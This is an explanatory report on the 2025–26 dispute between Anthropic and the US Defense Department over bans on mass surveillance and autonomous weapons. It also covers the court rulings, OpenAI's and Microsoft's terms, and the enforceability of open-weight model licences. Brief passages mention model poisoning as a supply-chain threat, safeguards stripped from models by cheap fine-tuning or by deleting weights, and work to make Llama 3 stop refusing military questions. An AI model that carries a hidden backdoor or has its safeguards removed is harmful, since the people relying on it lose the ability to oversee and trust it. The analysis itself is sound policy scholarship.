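In July 2025, the US Department of Defense signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies agreed to build prototypes of AI tools to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting", according to Biddle's article in The Intercept, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

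The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract papers by suing the government under the Freedom of Information Act. The purpose the companies agreed to, improving military advantage, sets hardly any limit by itself, since it covers software that reorders spare parts and software that ranks buildings for an air strike. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that the papers showed engineers working closely with the department on systems for "surveillance, targeting, and killing".

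The papers don't reliably show what each company forbade. The government heavily redacted many of them, and by September 2026 it had released only one contract covering work on classified networks, OpenAI's. The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' equivalents.

A companion story to Biddle's was headlined "The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No". A request like that concerns how the model behaves rather than what the contract permits, as did Scale AI's work to stop Llama 3 refusing military questions.

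### The two limits that Anthropic kept

Anthropic's limits are easier to establish because the company and the government argued about them in court. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history, and the two sides agree on most of it.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025, the Defense Department used Claude Gov, the version for national security work, on platforms run by Anthropic's partners. The usage policy for this work was much looser than the public one. By January 2026, it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic's first exceptions, in June 2024, had covered only foreign intelligence analysis, so they seem to have widened considerably.

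The bans on "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare" both stayed in place throughout. The second covers weapons that choose and attack targets without a person deciding to.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the department a different reason for each restriction. He argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to deal with. An agency might, for example, lawfully hold separate databases of addresses, purchases and journeys. No official could read them all, but a model could combine them into a profile of every person in the country, possibly without breaking any law. He objected to autonomous weapons because he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could cause.

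Lin described both bans as "a purely contractual limit". After supplying the model to the department or its main contractor, Anthropic could not see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. Anthropic had little more control over Claude on these military systems than Meta has over a downloaded copy of Llama.

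At first, the department did not treat the bans as a danger. After vetting Anthropic for 18 months, it gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance while the bans were in force.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025, the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let it, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses".

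An all-lawful-uses term lets the customer do anything the law allows, whatever the company's policy says, and the customer's own lawyers usually make the first judgement about what is lawful. Such a term would not have affected most of what the department did with Claude, because Anthropic's existing policy already permitted it. The term mattered for uses that were lawful but that Anthropic prohibited.

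Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but not these two. From December to early March, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei wrote that Anthropic based the limits on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that it was not "second-guessing" the department's operational expertise. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred one.

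Michael later gave a less flattering account of the talks, saying that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them "in real time" if it needed an exception to one of the bans. If his account is accurate, it is easy to understand the worry that an officer under attack might have had to phone a software company before using the model, though Anthropic was offering a way around its own ban. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

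Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned how the military used Claude in a particular operation. The executive had made the comment to a software vendor, and the court papers do not record whether it was about ethics, law or the model's abilities. Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop the department, its partners and other agencies from working with it, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

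These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is so important to national security that the government must have it. On 26 February, Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

### Trump and Hegseth respond

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Defense Department and similar agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to designate the company a supply chain risk and declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with Anthropic.

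Hegseth's order to contractors also applied to work unrelated to the military. A firm that sold boots to the army, for instance, could not have used Claude to answer its civilian customers' emails.

The formal notice arrived on 4 March. It relied on a 2010 law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which lets the secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive military computer systems. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert such a system. Congress had been worried about counterfeit parts and malicious code.

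Michael had written the department's reasons in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, one working day after Hegseth announced the decision. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter the model during a military operation, and that the company's terms gave it an "operational veto". Two days later, on the morning Anthropic received the notice, he emailed Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

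Civilian agencies that had no part in the argument over autonomous weapons cut off Claude or ordered staff to stop using it, most of them within a few days. They included the State Department, the Treasury, the Office of Personnel Management and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

Losing the July 2025 contract, worth at most $200 million over two years, was the smaller part of the pressure on Anthropic. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and several billion dollars in 2026. More than 100 business customers told it they were worried about the government's actions. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

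A private customer could have cancelled its own order but could not have told Anthropic's other customers to do the same. A company with more military business and fewer other customers than Anthropic might well have given in.

### What Judge Lin held unlawful

Anthropic sued on 9 March. Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

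Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for what it had said. The government had argued that it was reacting to a contract dispute and would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin did not accept this, because the two bans had been in place for two years without any recorded loss of trust, and the idea of a supply chain risk came up only after the dispute reached the newspapers. Michael himself had complained in a memorandum of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

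She also held that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process by giving Anthropic no warning of the designation and no chance to answer the reasons for it. A hearing would have been useful because the main reason was wrong. Anthropic could not disable or change a model already running on the department's systems, and the department and its cloud providers tested every new model before using it.

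By August, the government was arguing that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future model. It no longer relied on the claim that the company could interfere during an operation. Poisoning a model is possible in principle, but the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect, so its case against Anthropic in particular depended on distrust of the company.

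The designation also failed under the 2010 law. Lin read that law as aimed at hidden sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The law also required Hegseth to consider less drastic measures, and he had not properly done so. The department's rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on contractors' private dealings with the company, conceding that no law authorised it.

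Anthropic lost on one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and failed to prove some of its claims against individual agencies.

### What the government stayed free to do

Lin did not order the department to buy Claude or accept the two limits. The department remained free to choose another supplier and to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. She had made the same point in March, writing that a department worried about its chain of command "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

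Her ruling therefore protects a company from punishment for defending its restrictions, but the department can still insist on an all-lawful-uses term in every contract and turn away any company that refuses.

The First Amendment part of the ruling may also be less useful to a company that says little in public. Lin counted Anthropic's private explanations as protected speech too, but she inferred the government's motive largely from its anger about the public argument. A small supplier that quietly refused the same term and then lost its business could find it much harder to prove retaliation.

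Supporters of the department thought the judge had given its practical problem too little weight. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, agreed that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review. But he argued that a supplier creates uncertainty for commanders when it "reserves control over lawful military uses" of something they depend on.

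This is a good reason not to depend on such a supplier, but a weaker reason to forbid a contractor to use Claude in its civilian business. Anthropic also had no technical means of stopping a use it disliked, which weakens the argument further.

### A second court sides with the government

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth used two laws. He made the second designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges to that designation go to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

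| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law used for the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| First order | Suspended the measures, 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation, 8 April |
| Main ruling | Mostly for Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, by 2 to 1, 25 September |
| Other measures covered | Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings | None |

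In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to intervene, which left the second designation in force while the case went on. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the department obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

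In September, two of the three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the supply label on Claude. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for its view that keeping Claude in its information systems was the kind of risk the law covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He also found no violation of the Constitution. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

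The two courts applied different laws, one from 2010 and the other from 2018, so both rulings on those laws could be correct. Their disagreement about the Constitution is harder to reconcile because the facts were much the same.

In practice, the September ruling covers less than Trump and Hegseth announced in February. It supports excluding Claude from the military's own systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explained. It does not revive the order to civilian agencies or the ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic, both of which Lin had ruled unlawful.

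On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that he had skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its decision when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat.

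The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast. The government had also appealed against Lin's March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

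### Did the military stop using Claude?

In early March, the department's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by early September. Accounts conflict about what happened next.

According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began taking Claude off its systems. But government lawyers argued in the California court that Anthropic had suffered little harm because it had not yet lost its federal contracts. Lin replied that the contracts had survived because of her March order. In August, she referred to the version of Anthropic's tools "currently in use" by the department.

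The two accounts may describe different times, since the department had about three weeks to start removing Claude before Lin intervened. Or some contracts may have ended while others continued.

Meanwhile, in April, Anthropic offered government agencies access to Mythos, a newer model it was deploying for defensive cybersecurity work. News reports from that time, cited by Lin, indicated that NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun to use it. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so one part of the department was apparently adopting an Anthropic model while another was trying to get rid of the company's models.

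Lin's ruling for Anthropic did not settle the matter either. Deutscher (2026), in *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models*, noted that the company would also have to win in Washington before the ban was officially lifted. It lost there the following month. The military very probably kept using Claude until at least August. There is much less evidence for the months since then, and Claude may have been removed from some military networks but not others.

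### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon. The announcement included limits, including a ban on using OpenAI's technology to direct autonomous weapons. On its face, this ban is close to one of the two limits for which the government had just punished Anthropic.

Amodei did not think the limits were equivalent. In a leaked message to Anthropic's staff, he called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", according to Lin's summary. OpenAI had just won the business Anthropic was losing, so his opinion needs checking against OpenAI's own words.

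OpenAI's principles for national security work rule out domestic surveillance only if it is "unauthorized or unconstrained". The word "unauthorized" adds almost nothing to existing law, because a government agency already breaks the law when it carries out surveillance without legal authority. The word "unconstrained" adds a little, but most surveillance laws already set at least some conditions.

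Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans had no such adjectives, so it would still have applied if Congress had authorised the department to combine the databases of addresses, purchases and journeys.

Whether OpenAI's requirement of "appropriate" human authorisation for weapons adds anything depends on who decides what is appropriate. If OpenAI decides, it has kept a limit that could go well beyond the law, and something like the veto that Hegseth said no vendor would hold. If the department decides, the word places no new obligation on it.

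OpenAI's principles also bind the department only if the contract includes them. If the contract allows all lawful uses but the principles allow fewer, the department would rely on the contract.

A contract term that only repeats the law can still be useful. If the customer breaks the law, the supplier can also claim a breach of contract and perhaps end the agreement, even where nobody else has the right to sue. The term could also refer to the law as it stood on the day of signing, so that later changes in the law would not loosen it. But a supplier that cannot see how the military uses its model would rarely learn of a breach. If it did, it would have to argue about what a surveillance law means with the government that administers it.

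Much less is public about what Google and xAI accepted. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised its concerns, which suggests that neither company had resisted, but he said this while trying to win a negotiation. Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

### A general rule for military AI contracts

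The demand on Anthropic followed a general rule. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into all of the department's contracts for AI services. The order was in a memorandum on the department's AI strategy, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

The rule makes negotiation harder for every supplier. Before January, a company could ask for a limit and the official negotiating the contract could weigh it against the value of the model. Now an official who agrees to a limit has to explain why the contract departs from the secretary's instructions. If officials follow the memorandum, any new AI contract with Google or xAI should also contain the wording.

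The consequences for open-weight models could be just as large, even if the developer takes no part in the negotiations. Suppose a contractor wants to build a planning tool for the department on a model with a BigScience licence. The licence's flow-down clause requires the contractor to pass the use restrictions on to the department, but the memorandum requires the department to insist on the right to any lawful use. The contractor cannot grant rights it does not have, and a waiver from the developer would solve the problem only if it covered every lawful use.

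The contractor's easiest solution is to choose a model with a permissive licence, such as gpt-oss or Muse Glimmer. A developer that wants military contractors to build on its models therefore has a reason to drop its use restrictions, even if the department never asks it to.

The memorandum applies only to the Defense Department, and because it is an instruction from a secretary, not a statute, a later secretary could withdraw it without asking Congress. Congress could make the same rule permanent, or it could write into law Anthropic's two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In the second case, a contract term allowing all lawful uses would exclude both, and the limits would bind the department whichever company's model it bought.

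## Can the bans be enforced?

The provider of a hosted service can enforce its terms by cutting off a customer, as Microsoft did to an Israeli military intelligence unit in September 2025. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this, so it has to notice the breach, identify the user, have a legal claim, find a court with jurisdiction over them and obtain a worthwhile remedy. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, knew of no developer that had gone to court over responsible-use terms, even where there was clear evidence of misuse.

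Suppose an American developer releases an open-weight model under a licence that forbids military use, and someone fine-tunes a copy to pick out targets in drone footage. The developer's chances of enforcing the licence depend on whether the user is a private defence contractor, a foreign army or the US government.

### Noticing the breach and identifying the user

The developer receives no record of what people do with a downloaded model. McDuff and colleagues concluded in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* that tools for finding out whether users obey a licence are "severely lacking".

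Open-source projects usually find licence violations by scanning code automatically, reviewing it by hand or relying on reports from the public. A scanner can find a licensed program inside another product, but it is less likely to reveal what the program is used for, since the same vision model could count tanks or cattle. A large company may have staff who can look for misuse, but a university team or a small firm may not know who is using its model.

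*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* suggests two technical aids, fingerprinting and watermarking. In one version of fingerprinting, a model is trained to give a distinctive answer to a secret prompt so that the developer can recognise a copy later. A watermark is a hidden pattern in the model's output. Both could help to show which model someone is using, but the developer must be able to prompt the suspected copy or see its output, and an army that runs the model on a classified network allows neither.

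The researchers also want a public place to report violations, similar to the Open Source Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site where people already post such complaints. An unhappy employee might use it to report a contractor. Meta's best-known case, however, came to light because the Chinese researchers who built ChatBIT published a paper about it.

A developer that learns of a breach from a paper or press release can usually identify the user from the names given there. An anonymous copy on a file-sharing site is harder to trace. The developer also needs to know how the user got the model, because someone who received it from a third party may never have agreed to the licence.

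Because tracking is so difficult, McDuff and colleagues expect that some developers may instead try to make their models fail at forbidden tasks. This is unlikely to stop a determined user. Henderson and Lemley cite experiments in which researchers removed the safeguards from a version of ChatGPT with less than a dollar's worth of fine-tuning, and from another model by deleting about 3 per cent of its weights.

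### Does the developer own anything to license?

Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue that AI licences rest on "a house of sand", especially when the developer has released the weights.

An ordinary software licence gets much of its force from copyright, since users need the owner's permission to copy the program. Henderson and Lemley think copyright probably doesn't protect model weights, in which case users can copy them without the developer's permission and the developer has nothing to license.

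American copyright protects only the work of human authors, and the US Copyright Office asks whether a person had "creative control" over the result. A developer chooses the training data and the training method, but an automated process sets the model's weights, which are billions of numbers. The Copyright Office compares a person who writes a prompt for an image generator to a customer giving instructions to an artist. Henderson and Lemley think the developer's control over the weights is about as remote, or more so.

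The other reason is that copyright does not cover procedures, systems or methods of operation, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning an input into an output. McCabe (2026, *Shadow Derivatives*) also places weights outside copyright and traces the rule to an 1879 Supreme Court case about a bookkeeping manual. Copyright covered the manual, but anyone could use the bookkeeping system it described. McCabe, a former intellectual property lawyer for technology companies, sees this limit as a deliberate choice to keep useful methods free.

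One objection is that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though hardly anyone can read it. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is translated from a program that a person wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. That seems to describe accurately how developers make models, but a judge could still decide that the many human choices in designing and training a model amount to authorship.

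A developer might look for copyright in something other than the weights themselves:

- **The training data.** A developer could argue that the weights are a compilation of this material. It usually owns little of the material, though, and filtering web pages by machine may not be creative enough to earn protection. The argument would also help the writers and publishers who are suing AI companies, since they too say that models contain copies of their work.
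- **The software that runs the model.** Copyright probably does protect this, but it is fairly simple and the user can replace it with another program.

Even if copyright protects model weights, it might not help a developer enforce a military ban. American courts distinguish between a condition of a copyright licence and an ordinary promise in the same document. The owner can sue for infringement only if the broken term is tied to something copyright controls, such as copying or distribution. A ban on using a model to choose targets restricts what the model is used for, so a court could treat it as a promise and leave the developer with only a claim for breach of contract.

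### Can a contract do the job instead?

A contract can restrict what people do with something the developer does not own. But contract law in the United States is mostly state law, and federal copyright law overrides, or "preempts", state claims that would create a right equivalent to copyright. Preemption can defeat a claim even over material that copyright does not protect, because Congress left some things unprotected so that everyone could use them.

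Courts disagree about when copyright law preempts a contract claim. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court in Chicago held that a simple two-party contract is not equivalent to copyright, because it binds only the parties. Many courts follow that decision. In 2022, the federal appeals court in New York took a stricter view and rejected a claim by the lyrics website Genius that Google had copied its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius did not own the copyright in the songs, and the court held that copyright law preempted its claim because the contract was an attempt to control copying.

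In 2024 a California judge, William Alsup, went further in a case between the social network X and Bright Data, a company that collects public posts and sells the data. He wrote that X was trying to set up "its own private copyright system" by contract. He was especially troubled that X had imposed the terms on hundreds of millions of users. An AI licence that binds everyone who downloads a popular model could face the same criticism.

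Henderson and Lemley think that bans on training a competing model are the most likely to fail, because they come closest to controlling copying and also restrict competition. Terms on responsible use have a better chance because they deal with the purpose or effect of a use, and even Judge Alsup accepted that copyright law leaves room for state laws on matters such as privacy. By this reasoning, Black Forest Labs has a stronger case for its ban on military use of FLUX.1 [dev] than for its ban on training rival models on the model's images.

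A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it. Developers and hobbyists regularly repost models with the licence changed or missing, and someone who downloads such a copy may have no agreement with the original developer. The flow-down clause only partly solves this problem. If a small firm leaves BigScience's restrictions out of its contract with a defence contractor, BigScience may have a claim against the firm but will struggle to enforce the restrictions against the contractor, which never agreed to them.

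Other American laws offer little help, according to Henderson and Lemley. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to break the technical locks on copyrighted works, but a developer that publishes its weights has not locked them. The Copyright Office has also taken the view that getting round a model's safeguards does not count as breaking a lock. In 2021, the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed into a computer system do not break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, merely by using that access for a forbidden purpose. Trade secret law does not protect published weights because they are not secret.

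### Why developers have not sued

Developers have had suitable cases for enforcing their licences in court. People have used open-weight image generators to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent, which the licences would almost always forbid. The San Francisco city attorney sued the owners of websites that did this, but the models' developers did not.

Meta came closest to legal action in 2023, when it sent copyright takedown notices to websites hosting unofficial copies of its Llama model. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta gave up as the copies spread and some recipients disputed the notices.

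A developer has reasons to leave a breach of its licence alone, however much it objects to the use. AI companies train their models on material from websites, many of which forbid this in their own terms. If a developer persuaded a court to enforce its licence terms strictly, the ruling would give those websites a useful precedent. If the developer lost, every user would learn that the terms were weak. These risks explain a reluctance to sue better than the cost of a lawsuit does, because some of these developers are among the largest companies in the world.

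### What is left of the licence

The legal argument against enforcement is weaker when a company has accepted the terms directly. Users must click to accept the licence before downloading Llama from Meta's official page, and American courts generally enforce contracts made this way. They are less willing to enforce terms behind a link that users don't have to open. A contractor whose engineer clicked "I Accept" could still raise preemption, but could not easily claim there was no agreement.

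Licences can also deter companies that expect to win in court. Henderson and Lemley accept that a business may obey doubtful terms to avoid a long, expensive case, and they have seen AI companies threaten to enforce their terms. This supports the expectation of Contractor and colleagues that company lawyers would do most of the enforcing. But the people most likely to obey are often the least dangerous. A university researcher may abandon a useful safety test for fear of breaking a licence that a hostile army would ignore.

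Later court decisions have not settled the question. McCabe wrote in 2026 that courts had not yet examined the contract terms through which AI companies control what their models learn. The 2025 American rulings McCabe lists, in cases against Anthropic, Meta and the legal research company Ross Intelligence, concern whether developers may train on other people's work.

Two European courts considered model weights in November 2025. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a judge in London held that the Stable Diffusion model was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because its weights did not store them. A Munich court held in *GEMA v OpenAI* that song lyrics a model had memorised were present in its weights. Both cases were about whether weights contain someone else's work, and neither ruling establishes that the developer owns the weights.

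McCabe wants judges to look closely at contracts that give a company exclusive control over things copyright leaves free. Even if they do, military bans may be fairly safe, because McCabe's concern is mostly about competition, and a developer that forbids the use of its model in missiles gains no obvious advantage over its rivals.

The "house of sand" description seems too strong for a contractor that clicked to accept a clear ban on weapons work. It fits someone who received the weights from a third party much better.

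### The same breach by three users

The table follows the drone-targeting model through the five steps. It assumes that the user runs the model on its own computers.

| Step | Private contractor | Foreign army | US government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the breach | Possible if the firm advertises its product | Unlikely unless someone publishes details | Unlikely on a classified network |
| Identifying the user | Usually easy | Possible if a paper or report names the unit | Possible if records or reports name the agency |
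| Having a claim | Good if the firm accepted the terms | Doubtful, especially for a copy from a third party | Copyright if it exists, or contract if an authorised official agreed |
| Finding a court | An ordinary court | Immunity is a serious obstacle | Court of Federal Claims |
| Obtaining a remedy | Possibly an order to stop, with small damages | Probably nothing | Money |

The bans are easiest to enforce against a private American defence contractor, which has an address, a reputation and assets that a court can reach. Meta's Llama licence agreements send disputes to the courts of California, so a firm that accepted one could not easily object to being sued there.

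Getting a useful remedy is harder. Damages for breach of contract compensate the developer for its loss, and a developer that gives its model away loses little money when one more person uses it. Copyright would help more, because the owner of a work registered in time can claim statutory damages without proving a loss, up to $150,000 if the infringement was deliberate. Without copyright, the developer's best hope is a court order requiring the firm to stop, but a judge might decide that damages are enough.

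The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 protects foreign states, including their armies, from most lawsuits in American courts. The main exception that might help a developer sue a foreign army is for commercial activity. Courts judge whether an act is commercial by its nature, not its purpose, so an army that downloads software under a licence may be acting commercially, because any company could do the same. Choosing targets for air strikes is much harder to describe as commerce. The developer would also have to show a sufficient connection with the United States, which is difficult if the army downloaded a reposted copy and used it in its own country.

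Winning the case might not help either, because American law generally protects a foreign state's military property from seizure. American copyright law also does not normally cover copying that takes place entirely abroad. The developer could sue in the army's own country, but a local judge would then have to enforce an American company's ban against the national armed forces. In practice, the developer could complain publicly and refuse to deal with the army in future.

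**The US government.** The government can be sued only where it has agreed to be, and for copyright it agreed in 28 U.S.C. § 1498. If a federal agency infringes a copyright, the owner's only remedy is to sue the United States in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation", so the owner cannot get a court order to stop the infringement.

A developer can ask a judge to stop a company from using its model in a way the licence bans. If the US Army is the user, the developer can get at most payment under this law, and the army may go on using the targeting model as long as the government pays whatever the court awards.

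The Navy's dispute with Bitmanagement, a German software company, shows how small an award can be. Bitmanagement let the Navy install its 3D graphics program widely on condition that the Navy used a separate tool to limit how many people could run it at once. The Navy copied the program onto hundreds of thousands of computers but did not use the tool properly. In *Bitmanagement Software v. United States* (2021), a federal appeals court held that the Navy had infringed the company's copyright by breaking the condition. Bitmanagement asked for hundreds of millions of dollars but received $154,400, based on the fee the two sides would have agreed on for the Navy's actual use.

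That method works badly for a free model with a military ban, because the developer refuses to sell licences for military use and so has no price for them. The court could estimate a fee from other licences, or fall back on the statutory minimum, normally $750 for each work. The law also excludes claims that arise abroad, so the developer might get nothing for copies the army made at a base in Germany.

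The law protects contractors too. If a firm infringes a copyright while working for the government, with its authorisation or consent, the copyright owner must sue the United States instead of the firm. But a contractor that clicked to accept Meta's licence could still face a contract claim, because this part of the law covers only copyright.

If weights have no copyright, as Henderson and Lemley believe, the developer cannot sue under § 1498 and would need to prove that the government had made a contract. Only an official with the authority to bind the government can make one, so a sergeant who clicks "I Accept" may not have bound the army. Even with a valid contract, the usual remedy in the Court of Federal Claims is money. Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic does not change this, because it dealt with the punishment of a supplier, not the use of a model against its terms.

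### How Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit

A company that runs the service itself can enforce its terms without going to court. In January 2024, for example, OpenAI closed the account of a developer who had made a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, then a candidate for US president. Microsoft's dispute with the Israeli military is a better test, because the customer was a government at war.

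Microsoft supplied Israel's defence ministry with software, cloud storage and AI services, including translation, through its Azure platform. Its terms forbade customers to use its cloud and AI services to harm people and required safeguards such as human oversight, but they did not exclude armies. Microsoft (2025) said the ministry was bound by the same acceptable use policy and AI code of conduct as any other customer.

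Microsoft had also made an exception to its ordinary terms at least once. In the weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, it gave the Israeli government limited emergency help to rescue hostages, approving some requests and refusing others.

In May 2025, after complaints from employees and the public, Microsoft published the results of a first review. The company and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and read internal documents, and found no evidence that the ministry had broken the terms or that anyone had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza. But Microsoft acknowledged it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on clouds run by other companies.

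On 6 August 2025, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure to store recordings of phone calls from its mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. According to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026), the report described a system that collected and analysed millions of Palestinian mobile calls a day. Microsoft responded nine days later by announcing a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling, and said its standard terms prohibited this kind of use.

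Microsoft had promised its customers privacy, so the reviewers worked from the company's own records, such as accounts, internal documents and emails, and did not listen to the calls or open the stored files. These records supported parts of The Guardian's report, including details of the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had "ceased and disabled" a set of services to a unit in the defence ministry. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith based the decision on a rule against providing technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. Because the rule concerned a type of surveillance, Microsoft did not have to object to military customers in general.

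Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, but did not end its relationship with Israel. Smith said its work to protect the country's cybersecurity would continue. A provider that can switch off individual services can respond to one forbidden use without dropping the customer.

The process took seven weeks from The Guardian's report. Microsoft already knew who the customer was, and it did not need to prove in court that the ministry had broken a contract. If the ministry had wanted to challenge the decision, it would have had to sue. The developer of an open-weight model, by contrast, has to find a court to hear its case, and the user can keep using the model in the meantime.

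Hosting did much less to help Microsoft notice the breach. Its first review missed it, and Smith thanked The Guardian for information from outside sources that the company could not have obtained while respecting its customers' privacy. A host could monitor its customers more closely, but few governments would give secret work to a company that read their files. When a model runs on a government's own classified system, the company can also lose the ability to intervene, as Anthropic did.

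Cutting off Unit 8200 may not have stopped the surveillance. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the newspaper's request for comment. Microsoft could enforce its terms only on its own servers.

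Microsoft finished its inquiry in June 2026 and reported that its "factual findings remain the same", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* reported that the outside investigators had still not examined the contents of the military data, so it is unclear how much of the stored data came from mass surveillance, or exactly what the AI services did with it.

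The company promised closer checks before it signs contracts for national security work, and a review of how it oversees employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments. Checks before signing are sensible for a company that has promised not to read the customer's files afterwards, but they depend on the customer being honest about its plans.

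## Were the companies right to loosen the bans?

Whether a ban is a good rule is a separate question from whether a company can enforce it. The companies have good reasons for letting armed forces use their models for ordinary work, such as maintenance and logistics. Their reasons for dropping limits on weapons and surveillance are much weaker, because they depend on claims about the models and the law that the evidence only partly supports.

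### Does a ban restrain only the law-abiding?

A ban on military use of an open-weight model seems to put armies that respect contracts at a disadvantage and to protect nobody, because armies that don't respect them will download the weights anyway. Stallman, who founded the free software movement, supports the factual part of this argument in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, where he writes that a state that wants to torture people will ignore a licence that forbids it. The Chinese researchers who built ChatBIT also ignored Meta's ban. Clegg also argued that a worldwide standard for open models would emerge whether or not the United States took part, as it had with Linux and Android.

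The argument assumes that the ban was meant to preserve a balance between armies. Some people want a ban because they expect language models to help kill the wrong people, and in their view a ban does some good even if only one army obeys it. Whether that good is worth a military disadvantage is a question of values, which the ChatBIT case can't settle.

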